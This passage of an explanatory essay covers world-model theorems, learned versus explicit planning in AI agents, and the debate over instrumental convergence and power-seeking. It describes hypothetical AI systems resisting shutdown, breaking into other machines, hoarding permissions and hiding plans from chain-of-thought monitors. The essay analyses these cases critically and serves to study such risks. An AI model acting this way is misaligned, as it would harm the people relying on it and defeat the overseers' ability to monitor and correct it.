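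A goal in the theorem is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a household robot's goal could be to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The agent is competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If δ = 0.2 and the best possible chance is 90%, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

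From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate p̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most about 0.07 when n = 101 and about 0.007 when n = 10,001. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) on goals with 10,001 sub-goals reveals p to within about 0.02.

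To extract the model, an observer in effect offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.3, and the door closes again afterwards. The observer asks a robot either to press the red button and then have the door open at most r times in ten pulls, or to press the blue button and then have it open more than r times. The robot has to press a button before it pulls the lever, so its choice shows which result it treats as more likely.

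With r = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, so the best choice is blue. With r = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so the best choice is red. If the robot chooses perfectly, an observer who sees it switch from blue to red at r = 3 can infer that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36. More pulls would narrow the range. A less competent robot may switch at a slightly different point, so the formula includes δ.

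The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. If a robot has to open a door with a single pull of one of two levers, it only has to know which lever is more likely to work. It can choose perfectly without its choices revealing either lever's probability of working. Longer goals require more precise knowledge because the best choice depends on how often something will happen over many attempts.

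Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's competence assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with low average error, and the error fell as the agents could handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny, and extracting a model of a realistic environment would be much harder.

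The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state of its environment and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by choosing at random, although an observer gets a less precise estimate from a randomised agent. The proof for such agents requires δ to be below one half.

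Other assumptions also keep the theorem from applying directly to the networks in the earlier sections. It requires every state to be reachable from every other, but a captured chess piece doesn't return during the game, and a Sokoban box stuck in a corner stays there. The extraction also relies on giving the agent many different goals, while Leela's network and the Sokoban agent each have only one. A language model that follows varied instructions is closer to the agent the theorem describes, but nobody has shown that one is as competent as the theorem requires.

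### Why having a model is not the same as planning with it

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the probabilities, but not how the agent makes those choices. Richens and colleagues say they haven't proved the agent uses the model to plan.

Suppose a planner fills a lookup table with the best action for every goal and situation in some large set. An agent that only reads the table, without planning, will switch from blue to red at the same point as the planner, so an observer will extract the same probability from both. The table therefore contains a world model in the theorem's sense, although it doesn't store the number 0.3 anywhere and contains no prediction of what a pull of the lever will do. The observer calculates that prediction from the table's entries.

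"World model" is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from learned simulators to video generators, and adds that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world.

A better argument that a real agent of this kind would do some planning depends on the network's size. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with the number of sub-goals, so a table of answers quickly becomes too large to store. A compact network that handles most of these goals must work out many of its answers when it needs them. Representing the probabilities once and using them for every goal would be an efficient way to do this. Even so, the network might rely on a collection of good approximations, as chess networks seem to do in many positions.

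An experiment could help distinguish these possibilities. If researchers found where a network represents the probability that the lever works, they could lower that value and then give the network many different goals. A network that plans with this value should become less likely to rely on the lever for any of them, including goals that were not in its training. If the network's answers were stored separately, the change should affect few or none of them.

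## Does it matter for power-seeking risk whether planning is explicit or learned?

Planning matters to Carlsmith because it could lead a system to seek power. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that predicts the consequences of its actions may find that gaining power would help with its own. This idea, called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals converge on the same means, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing changes to their goals. The argument is the same whether the system makes predictions in a programmed search or inside a network, but planning inside a network may be much harder to notice and control.

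*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This harm is limited. The system would be far more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take back control of the grid. Carlsmith hypothesizes that if a system plans in pursuit of flawed objectives and understands what power would do for it, we should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways in at least some situations.

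Carlsmith treats this as an empirical claim that could have exceptions. Training might steer the grid system away from ever considering plans that involve taking power. He suspects this would be hard, because the system would have to keep overlooking an option that it could recognise and that would serve its goals. He also answers the objection that most people don't seem hungry for power by noting that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because the expected return is too low, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

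In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) states instrumental convergence in terms of decision theory. He concludes that it contains "at least an element of truth", though it may be of limited use for prediction.

### Power-seeking without planning

A system could also seek power without working out that power would help it achieve its goals. Carlsmith mentions in his footnotes that a system might come to value power for its own sake because having power correlated with good performance in training.

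Carlsmith also sketches a version of the argument based on generalisation. Suppose a system reliably brings about a certain outcome in many complex situations, then meets a new one in which power would help it do so. If we expect its behaviour to carry over, we should expect it to seek power there, whatever happens inside it. He finds this less convincing than the version based on planning. If the designers trained the system to achieve the outcome without visibly seeking power, that restraint might carry over too. And a system that succeeds in enough different situations may well do so by planning.

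It can be difficult to tell how much a trained agent plans, as in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, which Carlsmith describes. Two teams of agents played in a simulated environment with blocks and ramps. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for seeing them, but neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over. The hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it in their room. The agents had learned to control resources, but Carlsmith thinks it is unclear how much planning they did.

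A system acting from habit can only repeat the kinds of power-seeking that training rewarded. For example, an office assistant might learn to request extra permissions at the start of every task because this often helped in training. It would gradually collect access it didn't need, but the habit wouldn't lead it to discover a new way of gaining control. We could test for this by giving the assistant some tasks in which the extra access is plainly useless. An assistant acting from habit would request it anyway, but a planner wouldn't. In a discussion with Garfinkel, Carlsmith accepted that habits could produce something like power-seeking, but said that he mainly imagines systems that notice the value of power while modelling the world.

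### A theorem that doesn't assume planning

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result that applies to both planners and non-planners. In its simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple.

There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them, and a fruit gets it in four, so an agent that picks the highest score survives in four out of six. An agent that picks the lowest score also survives in four out of six, because a fruit gets the 0 equally often. Both agents usually survive because more endings leave them alive than dead, and because swapping the scores changes which ending they choose.

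The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, A and B, and a decision-maker with adjustable settings, such as the rewards used to train it. The decision-maker is retargetable from A to B if, for every setting that makes it favour A, there are n rearrangements that make it favour B, with no overlap between the rearrangements of different settings. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting,

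number favouring B ≥ n × number favouring A

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. If the agent can reach the outcomes in B only by staying switched on or holding resources, most settings will lead it to do so. The theorem places no conditions on how the agent decides, so it covers both a tree search and a network acting on learned habits, but it doesn't cover a program that always goes left regardless of the scores.

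A training method also has to be good enough to be retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores rooms and collects objects. DQN, a well-known learning method, never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it pursue anything outside. If a better method can find both a key in the first room and a sword in another, but stays in the first room, the key must be worth more to it than the sword. Swapping the two rewards will then make it leave.

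Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and could therefore eventually produce agents that seek power in the real world. They suggest that a very capable agent may use its model of the environment to pursue internal goals, and that different rewards would give it different goals. So although the theorem covers agents that don't plan, the dangerous agents they have in mind probably do plan.

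### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems give little support to fears of catastrophe. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for existential risk needs the last claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

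He also doubts that we can learn much by counting rearrangements of rewards. Someone who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. If we shuffled the moral scores of these actions, most arrangements would favour harming her, but that gives us no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to do so. Designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values.

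Thorstad's most effective example, "Dreamland", targets an earlier theorem by Turner and others that uses the same kind of counting. In that theorem, an agent that is switched off stays in a single state forever, so most reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the single state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent can move around, doing something like counting sheep in each state, but never leave. If the network is large enough, most reward functions will favour going there, and designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. If we find this absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, then the number of available states is not a good guide to what an agent would want.

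Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't establish how likely power-seeking is, since that depends on how accurately designers can give a system the goals they intend. Turner and Tadepalli also say that further work is needed to understand what their results imply for AI. Thorstad's evidence that systems will have acceptable goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But a model can describe the right action in a conversation and still act differently during a long task.

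His objections also leave part of Carlsmith's argument intact, because Carlsmith's hypothesis is about systems whose objectives are already flawed. Thorstad replies that a flaw may be trivial, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, and that someone still has to show why flaws would be large enough to matter. This reply applies equally to explicit and learned planners.

### Turning up the search

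An operator can make an explicit planner stronger by changing a single setting, such as the number of simulations, but the change can also affect which plan the planner chooses. Suppose a program schedules jobs on a company's computers to finish as many as possible. It can finish 10 an hour on the machines it is allowed to use, or spend two hours breaking into other machines and then finish 20 an hour.

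| Hours it looks ahead | Jobs finished with permitted machines | Jobs finished after a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 120 |

The program uses the permitted machines when it looks three hours ahead. With the setting raised to eight hours, it chooses the break-in, although its objective hasn't changed. A safety test at three hours would not have revealed the problem.

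A feedforward network has no such setting. To make it look further ahead, developers have to train it more or build a larger one, and they can test the new version before using it. This is an advantage, but the new version may also be the first to identify power as useful. Recurrent networks and language models that reason in writing fall in between, because an operator can give them more steps, but the effect is less reliable than in a tree search. The Sokoban agent, for example, did slightly worse with more than 16 thinking steps.

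Carlsmith agreed with Garfinkel that systems that improve their own policy by planning pose an additional danger. Such systems' behaviour can change without new data, so it is harder to anticipate.

### Reading the objective and the model

Anyone who can read the code of a simple chess program can find its model, the rules of chess, and its objective, winning. Planners for the real world could have a similarly open structure. Carlsmith imagines several systems that together do the strategic planning of a chief executive, though none of them plans alone. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on the company's earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. People could inspect the plans at each stage, or do some of the checking themselves.

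However, explicit planners often have learned parts. AlphaZero's search relies on a learned value network, and MuZero also learns its model. In an online exchange, Alex Turner and the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed about what AlphaZero is therefore trying to achieve. Turner had argued that training an agent with a reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue that reward, because the reward changes the network's weights and the resulting agent may pursue something else. Branwen objected that this overlooks systems that plan, such as AlphaZero.

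Turner replied that AlphaZero's search relies on value estimates that its network learned from past games, and that most of the program's strength doesn't come from searching on the reward itself. The whole program may therefore pursue something that only correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. He would agree with Branwen about a program that searched mainly on the actual reward.

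In Branwen's view, the network is only a cache that saves the search some work. With enough search, the tree reaches the ends of games, and true results replace the network's estimates, which corrects any overvaluing of captures. Branwen also pointed out that MCTS programs readily give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make winning more certain, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

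Branwen is right about a search with unlimited time. But with 800 simulations in the middle of a chess game, AlphaZero's search usually reaches few or no finished games, so the network's estimates largely decide the move. Training corrects these estimates in common kinds of position, but errors can survive in unusual ones, where Turner's description fits better. His description also fits better when the policy network plays alone, because there is no search to correct it. So reading an explicit planner's code may not be enough to tell us what it is aiming for.

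When a planner is entirely learned, researchers have to find both its model and its objective by experiment. They have made good progress with the Sokoban agent and can read its planned routes, but even there they found no separate value attached to each plan.

Written reasoning can make a language model's plans easier to monitor. If the model writes that it should first get the administrator's password, someone can stop it before it acts. This works only if the text includes the considerations that determine the action. A model computes things in each forward pass that it doesn't write down, so harmless text doesn't prove that it has no harmful plan. Developers who penalize a model for writing about forbidden plans may also accidentally teach it to leave them out of the text and still carry them out.

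### Predicting behaviour in new situations

If we know an explicit planner's objective and model, we can often predict what it will achieve in a new situation, even if we can't predict how. We can't rely on this with a learned planner, because other tendencies may override its planning. Leela's network sometimes finds a winning sacrifice and then rejects it for a safer move. A more general system might similarly find that gaining power would help, but not pursue it because training rewarded caution. In an unfamiliar situation, its caution might fail while its planning still worked, or the reverse.

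Carlsmith considers this one of the places where his argument is most likely to go wrong. To predict that a system will seek power, we need to know that it plans robustly enough to usually act on an advantage it is in a position to recognise. Evidence that it sometimes plans is not enough. Someone who shows that a network plans in a weak sense might then, without noticing, make predictions that hold only for a much more consistent planner.

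### Planning that nobody designed

Training can produce a planner that nobody intended to build, while explicit search has to be programmed. Carlsmith suggests that even a system trained to predict text might learn to make plans internally, and that its designers might be unable to tell. He gives more weight to the possibility that people will deliberately build planners because they are useful.

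Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for this kind of learned optimisation in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is a form of optimisation because it searches through possible weights for ones that perform well. The resulting network usually doesn't optimise anything itself. An image classifier, for instance, just produces a label. But training could also produce a network that runs its own optimisation, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training, so a safe training objective doesn't guarantee a safe network.

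Thorstad's 2026 paper discusses an agent that learned a different goal from the one its designers intended. In training, it used keys to open chests. When later placed in an environment with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A simple habit of walking towards keys would produce the same behavior, so this doesn't show that the agent was a mesa-optimizer. Thorstad expects such errors to become less common as systems train on a wider range of situations, and notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems. That may well be true, but it doesn't help us check a particular network's goals.

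Hubinger and colleagues call a network an optimizer only if it searches through options and scores them by an objective that it represents explicitly. A network could look ahead without doing either, for example by representing its next move and using it to choose the present one. The evidence that Leela's network and the Sokoban agent are optimizers in this sense is incomplete. Carlsmith's argument doesn't seem to depend on an explicit objective, because a system could notice that power is useful without representing its goals as a formula.

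### Why chess and Sokoban networks aren't dangerous

More computing power would help Leela win, but its network has no way to learn this. Its training included nothing about computers or people, so it lacks what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. A strategically aware system would plan using a model of the world that predicts, roughly as well as a person could, what resisting a shutdown would lead to. A longer search wouldn't give Leela such a model, since it would only examine more chess positions.

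These networks may do something like power-seeking within their games. Turner and Tadepalli say that an agent seeks power when it moves to states that are valuable for a wide range of goals, usually because those states keep many options open. The Sokoban agent arguably does this when it takes a longer route to avoid blocking a corridor. This is harmless because it only preserves ways of moving around a puzzle. An agent with access to bank accounts could keep its options open in much more worrying ways.

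Language models learn from text about computers, companies, governments and AI itself. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that a system trained on large amounts of internet text is hard to keep ignorant of its strategic situation. A model is strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense only if it also uses this knowledge to make plans. If such a model learned to look ahead in the real world as Leela's network does in chess, it could discover, without any programmed search, that power is useful.
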